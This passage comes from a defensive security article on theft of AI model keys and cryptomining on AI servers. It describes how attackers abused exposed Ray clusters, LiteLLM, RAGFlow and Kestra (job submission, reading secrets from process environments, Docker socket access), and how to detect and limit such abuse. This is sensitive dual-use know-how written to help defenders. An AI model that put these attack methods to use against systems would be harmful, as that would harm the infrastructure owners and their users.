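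Sources differ on how quickly to react. The FortiGuard account recommends acting on a first use of Bedrock only if there is a second sign, such as an unfamiliar address or a newly created user. Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident. Which advice fits depends largely on whether the operator knows what it has authorised. If it keeps a list of the accounts, models and regions its teams may use, anything outside the list justifies an immediate response. Without a list, a new model could just as easily be a colleague's experiment, so the operator needs a second sign before acting.

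### Short-lived credentials

A long-term access key works until someone disables it, so leaked AWS keys can still work after four years. Programs can instead request temporary credentials from the cloud's identity service that expire after, say, an hour. They request new ones automatically, so no permanent key has to be stored in their code or settings. If a temporary credential leaks into a public build log, it will have expired by the time someone finds it the next day.

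Temporary credentials do much less against a bot that uses them within ten seconds. They limit how long the bot can continue, but at the rate in Brucato's estimate, an hour of use still costs $1,920. An attacker who controls the machine can also keep requesting new credentials, just as the legitimate program does.

Some services accept only long-term keys, which the operator has to replace regularly. If the operator replaces them every 90 days, a key that leaks at a random time remains valid for another 45 days on average. Regular replacement therefore helps against old leaks, but the operator still needs to detect recent ones.

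A key's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. The intruder in the FortiGuard case could create a user and subscribe to models only because the leaked key had administrator rights. A support chatbot only needs permission to call one model. Staff who need wider rights should log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, because attackers also steal login sessions.

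### Secret scanning

A secret scanner searches code and other files for text that looks like a key. It's most useful before files are published, when it can block the upload. GitHub blocks such uploads by default on all repositories, according to Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026), though a repository's owner can turn this off.

Scanning only code misses keys stored elsewhere. Truffle Security also found keys in datasets and in Docker images, which are packaged copies of software that include its settings. An operator should therefore scan everything it publishes, along with its internal build logs and the older versions of its code. Deleting a key from the current version of a file leaves it in the history, where anyone can still find it. Scanners also have trouble with keys that have no recognisable format. Once a key has been public, even for a few minutes,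 the only safe response is to revoke it.

Decoy keys like those in hrbrmstr's experiment can fill some of the gaps. The operator puts a decoy key with no permissions next to its real secrets. No legitimate program uses the decoy, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence that someone has read the files around it. The decoy can't reveal a thief who copies only the real key.

### A key and a hard limit for each team

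Suppose ten teams share one key with a spending limit of $1,000 a day. A thief who gets the key can spend up to $1,000 a day, and all ten teams lose access once the limit is reached. If each team has its own key with a limit of $100 a day, a thief who gets one key can spend at most $100 a day, and only that team loses access. Separate keys also show which team's key leaked. Giving each application its own key is better still, because one application's use is easier to predict than a whole team's.

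Auth0 fairly objects that spending limits also stop automated work that depends on the model. An attacker can turn denial of wallet into denial of service by deliberately using up a limit. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping important applications on separate keys, with limits well above their normal use, but it still has to decide in advance how much it would pay to keep each one running.

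The model provider or cloud host has to enforce the limit. A limit in the operator's own gateway covers only requests sent through it, and a thief with a key issued by the provider can send requests directly to the provider. The key also must not have permission to change the limit, since a thief with a stolen administrator key could raise it.

A *billing alert* sends a message when spending passes a threshold but, unlike a spending limit, it doesn't stop the key from working. If spending continues at a constant rate, the further loss is that rate multiplied by the time it takes to add up the charges, notify someone and disable the key. Brucato estimates the rate at $32 a minute.

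| Time until the access stops | Loss at $46,080 a day | Loss at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $480 | $1,042 |
| 1 hour | $1,920 | $4,167 |
| 8 hours | $15,360 | $33,333 |
| 36 hours | $69,120 | $150,000 |

When abuse costs $32 a minute, spending passes a $1,000 alert threshold after about 31 minutes. If the billing figures are eight hours behind, the loss exceeds $16,000 by the time the alert is sent. If the abuse starts at 8 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m. on Sunday, the loss is $69,120.

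A thief can also stay below the alert threshold and spend a little every day for months. Alerts are still worth having, because they cost nothing and catch careless thieves. But a provider's "budget" setting may be either an alert or a hard limit, so an operator should test which it is by setting a very low amount on a spare key and exceeding it. Spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit, because requests already running may finish and add to the bill.

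### Turning off unused models and regions

Brucato's estimate multiplies the cost by four because the attacker can use the full quota in each of four regions. An operator that needs only one region and blocks the others reduces the possible loss to $11,520 a day. If it also has the host lower its quota from 500,000 to 50,000 tokens per minute, the possible loss falls to $1,152 a day. The lower quota must still cover busy periods, so it suits operators whose use is steady.

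Blocking expensive models has a similar effect. An application that uses a cheap model doesn't need permission to call the host's most expensive one. Sugue reports that Google recommends restricting keys by model and setting a quota for each model.

If a stolen key has permission to enable models, the thief can switch on one that the operator left off. The operator should deny that permission at a higher level than the individual account. On AWS, for example, a company can set rules for all its accounts that an administrator of one account can't override. The rules can block model calls in unused regions and new model subscriptions through AWS Marketplace, which would have stopped the FortiGuard attack at its second step. The drawback is that a team has to ask before trying a new model.

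### Invocation logs

AWS CloudTrail records calls to AWS APIs, including who made each call and from which IP address. This helps investigators find out how an intruder got in and which users the intruder created, but CloudTrail doesn't record prompts or answers. Bedrock's *invocation log*, which is off by default, can record those along with the number of input and output tokens, so investigators can see what the intruder did with the models.

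Turning on the invocation log may deter some resellers. According to its documentation, OAI Reverse Proxy won't use AWS keys with logging enabled, ostensibly to protect privacy. An attacker with enough permissions can turn the log off, so the operator should store the records in a separate account and set up an alert for any change to the setting. The log also records everything legitimate users type, which may include confidential information. The operator therefore has to restrict who can read it and decide how soon to delete it.

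Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alarm when these records show a long-term key listing the available models and then calling one within the same 15-minute window. Most legitimate Bedrock applications use temporary credentials and have no reason to list models, so the combination is unusual. The rule misses attackers who use temporary credentials, already know which model they want, or wait long enough between the two calls. It also works less well for operators whose own programs still use long-term keys.

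Detecting other patterns requires a baseline, a record of how much each application normally uses at different times of the day and month. Each of these patterns has a possible innocent explanation that someone has to rule out.

| Pattern in the logs | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Calls from an unfamiliar country or network | A travelling employee or a new supplier |
| Failed calls to models in several regions | A program with the wrong settings |
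| Many tiny prompts with answers of a few tokens | An automatic check that the service is working |
| First use of an expensive model | A trial by one of the teams |
| Far more tokens than usual | A new product, longer prompts or a poisoned web page |

An operator can look for use of a stolen key by comparing the provider's bill with its own application's records. If the provider bills for 50,000 requests and the application sent only 20,000, someone else probably sent the other 30,000. This comparison works even when a thief copies the application's usual model and prompt length, but the application must count every request it sends, including retries.

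### Automatic revocation

The last defence is to disable an abused key automatically. If a program detects the abuse and revokes access within 15 minutes, the loss at Brucato's rate is $480, compared with $69,120 after 36 hours. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) advises both security and finance staff to review unexpected spending. That is sensible for small increases, but a review that starts on Monday morning is too late to prevent weekend losses from a theft that began on Friday.

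The main drawback of automatic revocation is false alarms. Suppose an operator has 200 keys, and a rule wrongly flags each of them once a year on average. Automatic revocation would then cut off a legitimate application almost four times a week. The operator can reserve automatic revocation for strong evidence, such as the use of a decoy key, a key that appears in public code, or two suspicious signs together. For weaker evidence, it can temporarily lower the key's spending limit and notify the owner. Giving each application its own key also helps, because a mistaken revocation then stops only one application.

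Revoking the leaked key may not be enough, because temporary credentials the attacker has already obtained can remain valid until they expire, and any users and Bedrock keys the attacker created continue to work. The automatic response should first block model calls for the whole affected account, if its legitimate applications can tolerate the interruption. Investigators can then use CloudTrail to find every identity the attacker created, whether with the stolen key or through another new identity, before they restore access.

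## Closing exposed clusters, gateways and model servers to intruders

Revoking a key does little against an intruder who can run programs on the operator's machines. The intruder can mine cryptocurrency, copy each new key as someone installs it, and attack other companies from the cluster. In most published cases, intruders got in through an AI program that anyone on the internet could reach and that had no login or one they could bypass.

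### Software that exists to run submitted jobs

An attacker who wants an ordinary web server to run a program has to find a mistake in its code, but an orchestrator such as Ray runs programs by design. A data scientist sends Ray a job, which can contain any command, and Ray runs it on whichever machines have free processors. If strangers can reach the address where Ray accepts jobs, and Ray doesn't require authentication, they can do everything the data scientist can. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) point out in *ShadowRay 2.0* that tools that search code for mistakes won't find this problem, because Ray needs to run arbitrary code to work.

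Other AI software has similar features. Kestra, which automates workflows, runs scripts as steps in them. The LiteLLM gateway has a test function that can start other programs on its host machine. Model servers that only answer prompts are less dangerous, but many do more. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* examined servers running Ollama, an open-source program for running models on one's own computers. Nearly half of those reachable from the internet had tool calling, which lets a model run code or contact other systems.

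### The flaw that Ray's developer disputed

Anyscale, which develops Ray, long left Ray's job interface without a login. In November 2023, CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, listed this behaviour as CVE-2023-48022. A remote attacker can run any code on Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 by submitting a job, according to *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Security researchers rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*.

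NVD marks the entry as disputed. Anyscale called the behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature", according to VentureBeat, and said that Ray belonged only in a strictly controlled network. That was a reasonable description of the design, since outsiders can't submit jobs to a cluster they can't reach. But it also meant that no fixed version existed, so an operator who had exposed a cluster by mistake would remain just as vulnerable after installing every update.

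Attackers were already using the open interface about two months before the CVE entry appeared. MITRE ATT&CK dates the first ShadowRay campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. The attackers opened remote command lines on the clusters, gained full control of some machines, copied password hashes and mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs with XMRig, an open-source mining program. The security company Oligo disclosed the campaign in March 2024. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, but did not add a login for another 20 months.

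### How ShadowRay 2.0 spread

In early November 2025, Oligo found a new group using the same open interface. Oligo's Lumelsky and Elbaz think this campaign may have begun as early as September 2024.

The attackers first sent a small job to large numbers of internet addresses. The job only contacted a server they were watching, which let them identify every vulnerable cluster that ran it. A second job counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them, apparently to leave enough for the owner's work to continue.

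To spread from one machine to the rest, the attackers used a Ray feature that lets a program choose where a task runs, which is useful when a particular machine already holds the data. Their job retrieved a list of all working machines from Ray and assigned the same script to each. Ray's scheduler then distributed the miner, so the attackers needed no further passwords or software flaws. They also hid the GPU load from Ray's monitoring page.

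Each infected machine downloaded the latest script every 15 minutes, so removing the miner without removing the scheduled download achieved little. The scripts came from an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code, until GitLab removed the account on 5 November. The attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they were back within two hours. Reporting such accounts is worthwhile, but a victim can't rely on it to end an attack.

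One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The miner was using all the processing power of about 60% of the machines, so at that price the owner was losing roughly $4,900 worth of computing a day. The attackers' scripts also killed rival miners and other programs that used more than a quarter of a processor, which could include the owner's jobs.

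Besides mining, the attackers found cloud credentials and took database passwords. One machine gave them access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. They also used some clusters to search for further victims, and ran a tool for connection-state floods against other sites. An exposed cluster can therefore become a source of denial-of-service attacks against other operators.

### Ray gets a login

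Three days after Oligo published its report, Anyscale announced a login for Ray in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). The login uses a shared secret called a token, which is unrelated to tokens of text. Every machine in the cluster and every program that submits jobs must present the same secret, and Ray rejects requests without it.

Version 2.52.0 shipped with the login off by default, although the announcement described the feature as "opt-out", which suggests that it was on unless someone turned it off. This default received its own CVE entry (GCVE, 2025). An operator who upgraded and assumed the login was active would still have had an open cluster.

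Version 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that left Ray exposed even on a private network. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how an attacker could reach Ray on a developer's laptop through the web browser. Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking the browser name sent with each request, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that name. The attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a program on the laptop as part of the attacker's website. If a developer visited a malicious page or merely saw a malicious advertisement, the attacker could run commands on the laptop. On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix became available, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

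Ray's developers have since changed the default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on when a program starts a new cluster on its own machine. If an administrator uses a command to start a cluster's main machine, the login is on only if a secret already exists. Otherwise, the cluster starts without the login and logs a warning. Version 2.61 turns the login on for every cluster unless the operator disables it.

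Even then, Ray's login has limits. The secret doesn't expire, everyone who uses the cluster shares it, and it travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Ray also doesn't separate one job from another, so anyone with the secret may be able to interfere with other users' work. Ray's security guide describes the login as an addition to a controlled network, not a replacement for it.

### Counting exposed servers

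Published counts of exposed Ray servers differ by a factor of several hundred. They measure different things, and the largest is the least certain.

| Source | Date | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | March 2024 | 315 | Hosts affected by CVE-2023-48022 |
| Oligo | 2024 | A few thousand | Ray servers visible on the internet |
| Oligo | November 2025 | Over 200,000, or more than 230,000 | Ray servers listed by the search engine Shodan |

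Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) adds that 77% of its 315 hosts also had an exposed login page. Ray had no login at the time, so some of these clusters may have been behind another program that required one. If so, the number of vulnerable clusters could have been even lower, although a single scan may also have missed some.

Lumelsky and Elbaz give both larger figures for November 2025 and acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots. They describe the growth from "a few thousand" as tenfold, but a tenfold rise to 200,000 would have started from about 20,000. Their count of victims also varies. In 2024, eSecurity Planet reported that Oligo had found hundreds of compromised servers, but the 2025 report gives thousands for the same research. Oligo sells protection for this kind of software, so it has an interest in high figures.

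The total of 230,000 is therefore best read as the number of addresses that appeared to be running Ray in one search engine's results. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised and didn't say how large it was. Their report is much better evidence that attackers took over some very large clusters than of how many clusters were open.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers can vary widely with the counting method. SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 over 293 days, but a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. longform.social reported 25,000 to 30,000 in a snapshot from May 2026. The 175,000 total includes every server that appeared at any time during the 293 days, so the snapshot is closer to what an attacker could find on a given day.

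Attackers can use an exposed model server for LLMjacking, cryptojacking or both. Zenity Labs ran decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers between March and May 2026 and caught three operators using them as free models for hacking tools. On another decoy, Akamai found a program that could install a miner and run commands with the same permissions as Ollama.

### Microsoft's three cases

Microsoft's August 2026 account of three break-ins, only two of which ended in mining, gives more detail about what intruders look for.

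| System | Likely way in | Secrets sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, an AI gateway | Two flaws that together let an outsider run commands | Provider keys, the gateway's master key, database login and records of users' keys | Stolen keys, a lasting way back in and mining software |
| RAGFlow, a document-search system | The exposed application; the exact flaw is uncertain | Provider keys, as administrators entered them | Altered software that copied new keys; no miner |
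| Kestra, a workflow orchestrator | A flaw that bypassed the login | Passwords and keys of other programs on the same machine | Mining, followed by further data collection |

In the LiteLLM case, one flaw let a logged-in user run commands through the gateway's test function. The other, in the web framework Starlette, could let a request through without a valid login. After getting in, the attackers read the gateway's *process environment*, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords. These settings included the address and password of the gateway's database, which was hosted elsewhere. Microsoft reports that the attackers used them to copy the table of models and the table of keys that the gateway had issued.

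RAGFlow finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to a model. The attacker first got a RAGFlow server to fetch a web address the attacker had supplied, probably as a test. The attacker did not run code until several days later, so an operator who noticed the odd outgoing request could have had time to react. The attacker then changed the RAGFlow code that saves provider keys so that it also sent each new key to the attacker. The application continued to work normally. An operator who replaces the stolen keys before removing the altered code gives the attacker the new keys as well.

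The Kestra attackers bypassed the login and created a workflow that ran their own script. From there, they reached Docker, the program that managed the machine's containers (packages that each run a program separately from others on the same computer). They used Docker to get the environment settings of all the other running containers. They also installed XMRig and later ran another script to collect data.

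In September 2026, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). These attacks evidently extended beyond the three organisations that Microsoft investigated.

### PoeLLM and a gateway to Bedrock

A botnet called PoeLLM used one of the same LiteLLM flaws on a much larger scale. Markovic (2026) reports in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* that Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, found more than 3,400 compromised servers. The operation began in April 2026, and most victims seemed to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds more were running Gotenberg, a PDF converter, or Gitea, a program for managing code. Unlike the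 large Ray and Ollama totals, the PoeLLM count excludes servers that were merely reachable.

From May, the attacker mainly searched the internet for servers on ports 3000 and 4000, the numbered entry points where Gotenberg and LiteLLM accept connections by default. When the attacker found a vulnerable server, they made it download the malware, which mined cryptocurrency and searched for more victims.

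The malware got the address of its current control server from a poem on GitHub, converting four words from fixed places in the poem into the four numbers of the network address. The attacker could move to a new server by changing a few words. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reports at least a dozen such changes. Many of the control servers never appeared on the shared lists that defenders use to block known attackers. The malware would also let the attacker steal credentials or use the victims' models, but the researchers have not established whether the attacker did anything beyond scanning and mining.

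In July 2026, Darktrace described a smaller case involving an AWS machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which connected applications to models on Bedrock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). On 12 June, the machine downloaded XMRig and repeatedly contacted mining servers, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). Because the machine had permission to use Bedrock, the intruder could presumably have run models at the owner's expense too.

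Darktrace did not establish how the intruder got in, and it found no evidence linking the attack to the known LiteLLM flaws. Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* notes that SSH, the standard service for remote administration, was open to the whole internet. SSH is therefore a plausible way in, so updating LiteLLM alone might not have helped.

### Find every server

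Hardening starts with a list of every orchestrator, gateway, model server and supporting program, with its version, its owner and the networks that can reach it. The list is usually longer than expected. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* cites a finding that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software. Saglam recommends looking for old versions of Ray in places teams tend to forget, such as container images, automated build machines and notebooks that have been running for months.

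The operator should then test its public addresses from outside its network. PoeLLM's attacker found victims by scanning two standard ports, and an operator who scanned those ports first would have found its exposed servers. The test has to include ordinary tools like the PDF converter Gotenberg, since an intruder can enter through one and reach the AI gateway beside it. For Ray, Anyscale's free checker lists the ports a cluster uses and can test whether they are reachable.

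The remaining steps can only protect servers that are in the inventory. It goes out of date quickly if developers can start new machines, so the outside test should run automatically, perhaps every day.

### Put management interfaces on private networks

A cluster's management page should accept connections only from the machines and people that need it. Administrators can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN) or an encrypted SSH connection. This restriction would have stopped the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns from submitting jobs over the internet and kept PoeLLM's scanner away from private gateways. If the Darktrace intruder did use SSH, restricting SSH to the administrators' network would have stopped that attack too.

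Clusters often become public because a program is set to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which means it accepts connections through every network interface of its machine, including any public one. Administrators choose this setting to get rid of connection problems. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend giving the program a specific internal address instead and putting a firewall in front of it. Some platforms provide part of this protection. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, for example, isolates Ray clusters and controls access to them by default.

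Customers have to be able to send requests to a public gateway, but they don't need its administration pages or test functions. The operator can publish only the address that accepts prompts and keep everything else on the internal network. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, this would probably have blocked the attack, which went through a test function.

Everyone on a private network can still submit jobs. If a whole company shares one network, an infected laptop in the sales department can reach the GPU cluster. The operator should allow access only from the few systems that submit jobs. Even then, the browser attack on Ray could reach a cluster that accepted connections only from the developer's own laptop.

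### Require a login everywhere

Ray's login would have stopped ShadowRay 2.0 even on a public port, because the attackers had no secret to send with their jobs. It also stops the browser attack, since a malicious page can't read the secret. Operators on version 2.52.0 or later should turn it on rather than rely on the default. On Kubernetes, Ray's installation software can create a random secret and distribute it to the cluster.

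Turning on Ray's login can at first keep worker machines from joining the cluster. In versions where the login isn't yet the general default, a worker ignores the secret unless its own login setting is also on. A team under pressure may respond by disabling the login everywhere. Ray logs a warning whenever the main machine starts with the login off, so the operator can set an alert for that message.

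Operators can also protect Ollama servers and similar programs by putting them behind a gateway that checks keys, provided that nobody can bypass it. This would have kept out the people who used Zenity Labs' decoys as free models.

A login doesn't protect a service if the software that checks it has a flaw. Attackers bypassed Kestra's login, and the attackers in the LiteLLM case probably did the same. In November 2026, CISA listed a similar flaw in GPUStack, a program for managing models on GPUs. Security NEXT's *米当局、悪用確認脆弱性4件に注意喚起* (2026) explains that attackers could gain administrator access by forging parts of a web request, or when the proxy in front of GPUStack was configured in certain ways. An operator who adds a proxy should test whether requests can get around it before relying on it.

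### Install fixes within days

Installing updates promptly would probably have kept intruders out in the LiteLLM and Kestra cases and prevented many of PoeLLM's infections. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises upgrading LiteLLM to version 1.84.0 or later. It also warns that other applications may specify an older version, so vulnerable code can remain after the main gateway is upgraded.

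CISA's catalogue helps operators decide what to fix first, because it lists flaws that attackers are using. US civilian agencies had three days to deal with the Ray browser flaw after CISA listed it, and three days is a sensible target for any management interface on the internet. But a listing can come long after the first attacks, so operators should not wait for one. If an update would take too long to test, they can disconnect the interface or turn off the vulnerable function in the meantime.

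Patching alone would not have stopped either ShadowRay campaign, because no update changed the open interface until after Oligo's second report. Updates also carry risk, as attackers have published poisoned versions of LiteLLM. The operator needs to install updates quickly and from a verified source.

### Give each program few permissions

An intruder who takes over a program gets its permissions, so the operator should run each gateway under its own account, without administrator rights, and let it read only the database tables it needs. In the LiteLLM case, this could have limited access to other data in the database, but not to the tables of models and keys the gateway uses every day.

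Cloud permissions need the same care. The Darktrace gateway would have broken without its Bedrock permission, but limits on models, regions and spending, as for any key, would have reduced the possible loss. A cloud machine can often get its credentials from an internal address, so an attacker may be able to steal them without running a program on the machine. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that attackers stole credentials this way through a flaw in MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments. The flaw let them make MLflow's server send requests to internal addresses.

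The operator of a Ray cluster is responsible for separating its users. Two teams that shouldn't see each other's data need separate clusters, or another layer that keeps their jobs apart. Access to storage needs limits as well. If the machine in the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign could have opened only the files for its current job, the attackers would not have found years of the company's work on it.

Limiting permissions does little to stop mining, because a miner needs only processing time. Blocking programs from running in temporary folders makes mining slightly harder, but it can break legitimate software that uses those folders. Microsoft recommends the block where practical, since the attackers in the LiteLLM case stored and started programs there.

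### Keep the container-control socket away from workers

Programs control Docker through a *socket*, a local connection point. A program with access to the socket can list the other containers and read their settings, and can usually start new containers with wide access to the machine. Some workflow programs have this access because they start a container for each task.

This access made the Kestra attack much worse. The attackers had taken over only the workflow program, but through the socket they could read passwords and keys from every running container on the machine. Without the socket, they could still have run a miner inside Kestra's own container, but they could not have read the other containers' secrets that way.

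An operator can give the job of starting containers to a separate service that accepts only a few kinds of request. This takes more work to set up and may rule out some workflows. If a workflow needs the socket, it should run on a machine with no other tenants and no valuable credentials.

### Take secrets out of process environments

Environment settings are a convenient place for passwords because almost every program can read them, but intruders can read them just as easily. The attackers in the LiteLLM case searched the gateway's environment for words such as "token" and "password", the Kestra attackers collected the environments of other containers, and the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers found database passwords in the settings of Ray jobs.

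Microsoft recommends a managed secret store, a service that checks a program's identity before giving it keys. This would have defeated the simple searches in all three attacks, but it would not have fully protected the keys. A gateway must have a provider's key in memory when it sends a request, and an intruder with the gateway's identity may be able to get the key from the store. The store can still record each request for a key, limit which keys the gateway can obtain, and replace keys without anyone editing the gateway's settings.

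A secret store would not have protected the keys stolen in the RAGFlow attack, because the attacker copied them as administrators typed them into the application. Making the application's files read-only would have helped more, because the attacker had to change them to install the copying code. The operator can also regularly replace the container with a clean copy from a trusted image. This removes changes inside the container, but not those in storage that survives the replacement.

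### Control outgoing connections

Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine can contact. An AI gateway needs to reach its model providers, its database and perhaps a few other services, so the operator can allow those and block everything else.

A default block would have limited nearly all of these attacks. In the PoeLLM campaign, a vulnerable server had to download the malware from the attacker's server, and that connection would have failed. The altered RAGFlow code could not have sent keys to the attacker. Miners in the Kestra, Darktrace and ShadowRay 2.0 cases could not have reached their *mining pool*, a service that distributes work among miners and pays them for results. The owner would still have had to remove the intruder, but the intruder would have had less to gain from the attack.

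A list of permitted destinations works better than blocking unusual ports or known bad addresses, because defenders don't have to know the attacker's address in advance. ShadowRay 2.0's miners used encrypted connections on port 443, the same port as ordinary secure websites, and PoeLLM's operator could change the control server by editing a poem. The list should apply to the network rather than to particular tools, because attackers can switch tools. The LiteLLM attackers had prepared three different programs for sending out stolen data, in case one was missing or blocked.

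DNS needs its own filter because a machine that can't connect to an attacker's server may still be able to look up the server's name. The attacker can see from the lookup alone that a command has run, and can also hide stolen data in the names being looked up. GreyNoise recommends blocking the domains of the public callback services that attackers use to detect these lookups. This would have hidden vulnerable clusters from ShadowRay 2.0's first search, although attackers can switch to a domain of their own.

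Strict egress control is difficult on research clusters because users constantly download models, datasets and code. Allowing all of GitHub would also allow downloads of the miners that attackers store there. The operator can instead keep approved copies on an internal server, though this causes some delay when someone needs a new package. If that is too restrictive for research, the operator can still apply the strict rule to gateways and production model servers, whose connections change much less often.

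An attacker may also be able to collect data without any outgoing connection. In the Kestra case, the later script saved its results in Kestra's own storage, where anyone who could bypass the login could probably have read them.

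## Detecting cryptocurrency mining on AI hardware

Strict limits on outgoing connections would stop most miners, but many research clusters can't use them. Operators therefore also need to detect mining after it starts. High GPU load alone is weak evidence of mining, because the owner's jobs cause it too, and an intruder who controls a machine can change the load it reports.

### What a miner computes

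A cryptocurrency records payments in a shared ledger, and miners compete to add the next block of payments to it. A Bitcoin miner collects unconfirmed transactions into a block, as *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains. The miner then adds an arbitrary number to the block and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. If that number is below a target, the miner may add the block and receives new coins. If not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. With a 256-bit hash and a target T, each attempt succeeds with probability

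p = T / 2²⁵⁶

so a miner needs 1/p attempts on average. Nobody can tell in advance which attempt will succeed, so the only way to win more often is to make more attempts per second. A single computer might take years to find a block. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, which pays them for easier results, called *shares*.

A coin's hash function determines which hardware earns the most from mining it. Companies build chips specifically for Bitcoin's function, so hijacked GPUs would earn almost nothing from it. Monero's function, RandomX, makes the miner run short, randomly generated programs that keep reading from about 2 GB of memory. An ordinary processor (CPU) handles such varied instructions well, whereas a GPU works best when thousands of calculations follow the same steps. Intruders who install XMRig to mine Monero therefore mostly use the CPU, although XMRig can also run on GPUs.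 Other coins, such as Conflux, are better suited to GPUs.

AI servers have both CPUs and GPUs, so some intruders install a miner for each. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign against servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images. The attackers mined Monero on the CPU with XMRig and Conflux on the GPU with lolMiner. An operator who watched only GPU load would have missed the Monero mining. The attackers also added a ComfyUI component named "GPU Performance Monitor", which downloaded the malware again every six hours.

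### Pearl, a coin that uses the arithmetic of AI

Pearl is a cryptocurrency whose miners multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. It launched on 27 April 2026, according to *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026). A Pearl miner chooses two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and publishes a hash that commits it to them. It then adds noise derived from that hash, multiplies the matrices, and hashes pieces of the result, looking for a hash below the target.

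In principle, the matrices could come from a language model answering a customer, so that one calculation produces both an answer and a chance of new coins. But the network checks only that the multiplication is correct. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found 4,803 pieces of text related to mining in the most widely used mining program, and none related to AI software. Basu also wrote a mining program that used random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its shares. Running a real model alongside the mining would slow the mining by an estimated 10% to 30%, so miners have a reason not to run one.

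Philpot, who works for a company that sells GPUs, says the same miners run inference that nobody asked for. Basu's evidence suggests they run no inference at all, although a program's text can be disguised and the network data covered only about 21% of Pearl's computing power.

Pearl removes one possible warning sign for operators, because a GPU that multiplies matrices all day could be serving a model, training one or mining. The other measurements are more useful.

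| Measurement | Pearl mining | Serving a large model | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU computing load | 95–100%, nearly constant | Changes with the number and type of requests | High, with pauses to exchange or save data |
| GPU memory in use | 2.7–3.7 GB | 16–40 GB for the model's weights | Usually most of what is available |
| Share of memory speed in use | Below 30% | 60–80% | Depends on the model |
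| Network traffic | Short, regular messages to a pool | Prompts in, answers out | Heavy traffic between GPUs and from storage |

Basu measured the load and memory figures for mining on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X. The inference figures are what Basu expects when a server handles many requests at once. They fit how model servers work, since decoding an answer requires a lot of reading from memory. But a server that mostly processes long prompts would have a higher computing load, and a small model needs much less memory.

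Miners can also imitate other workloads. A miner could reserve 40 GB of memory it doesn't need, or run at partial load, as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers did when they requested only 60% of a cluster's processors. Miners for other coins may also use memory more heavily than Pearl miners do. A suspicious profile is therefore a good reason to investigate a machine, but a normal profile doesn't rule out mining.

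Mining produces so little network traffic that an operator looking for unusually large transfers would probably not notice it. In a test of about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s, Basu's pool accepted 10,683 shares, or roughly 22 a minute.

### A miner's income and the owner's cost

A miner's expected income depends on its share of the whole network's speed:

daily income = (h / H) × B × R × P

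where h is the miner's speed, H the network's speed, B the number of blocks per day, R the coins paid per block and P the price of a coin. For early June 2026, Basu uses 800 blocks a day, 2,674 coins per block and a price of $0.76, which comes to $1.63 million a day for all Pearl miners together. The network was about as fast as 320,000 RTX 3090s, so one such card earned about $5.08 a day, or 21 cents an hour. Renting one cost about 20 cents an hour at the cheaper end of the market.

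People who rented GPUs to mine were therefore close to breaking even. An intruder pays no rent, so almost all of the income is profit. The table compares Basu's income estimates with the median rents on the GPU marketplace Vast.ai on 31 May.

| GPU | Miner's income per hour | Median rent per hour | Income as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.20 | $0.34 | 58% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.67 | $0.94 | 71% |
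| H100 | $1.63 | $4.18 | 39% |

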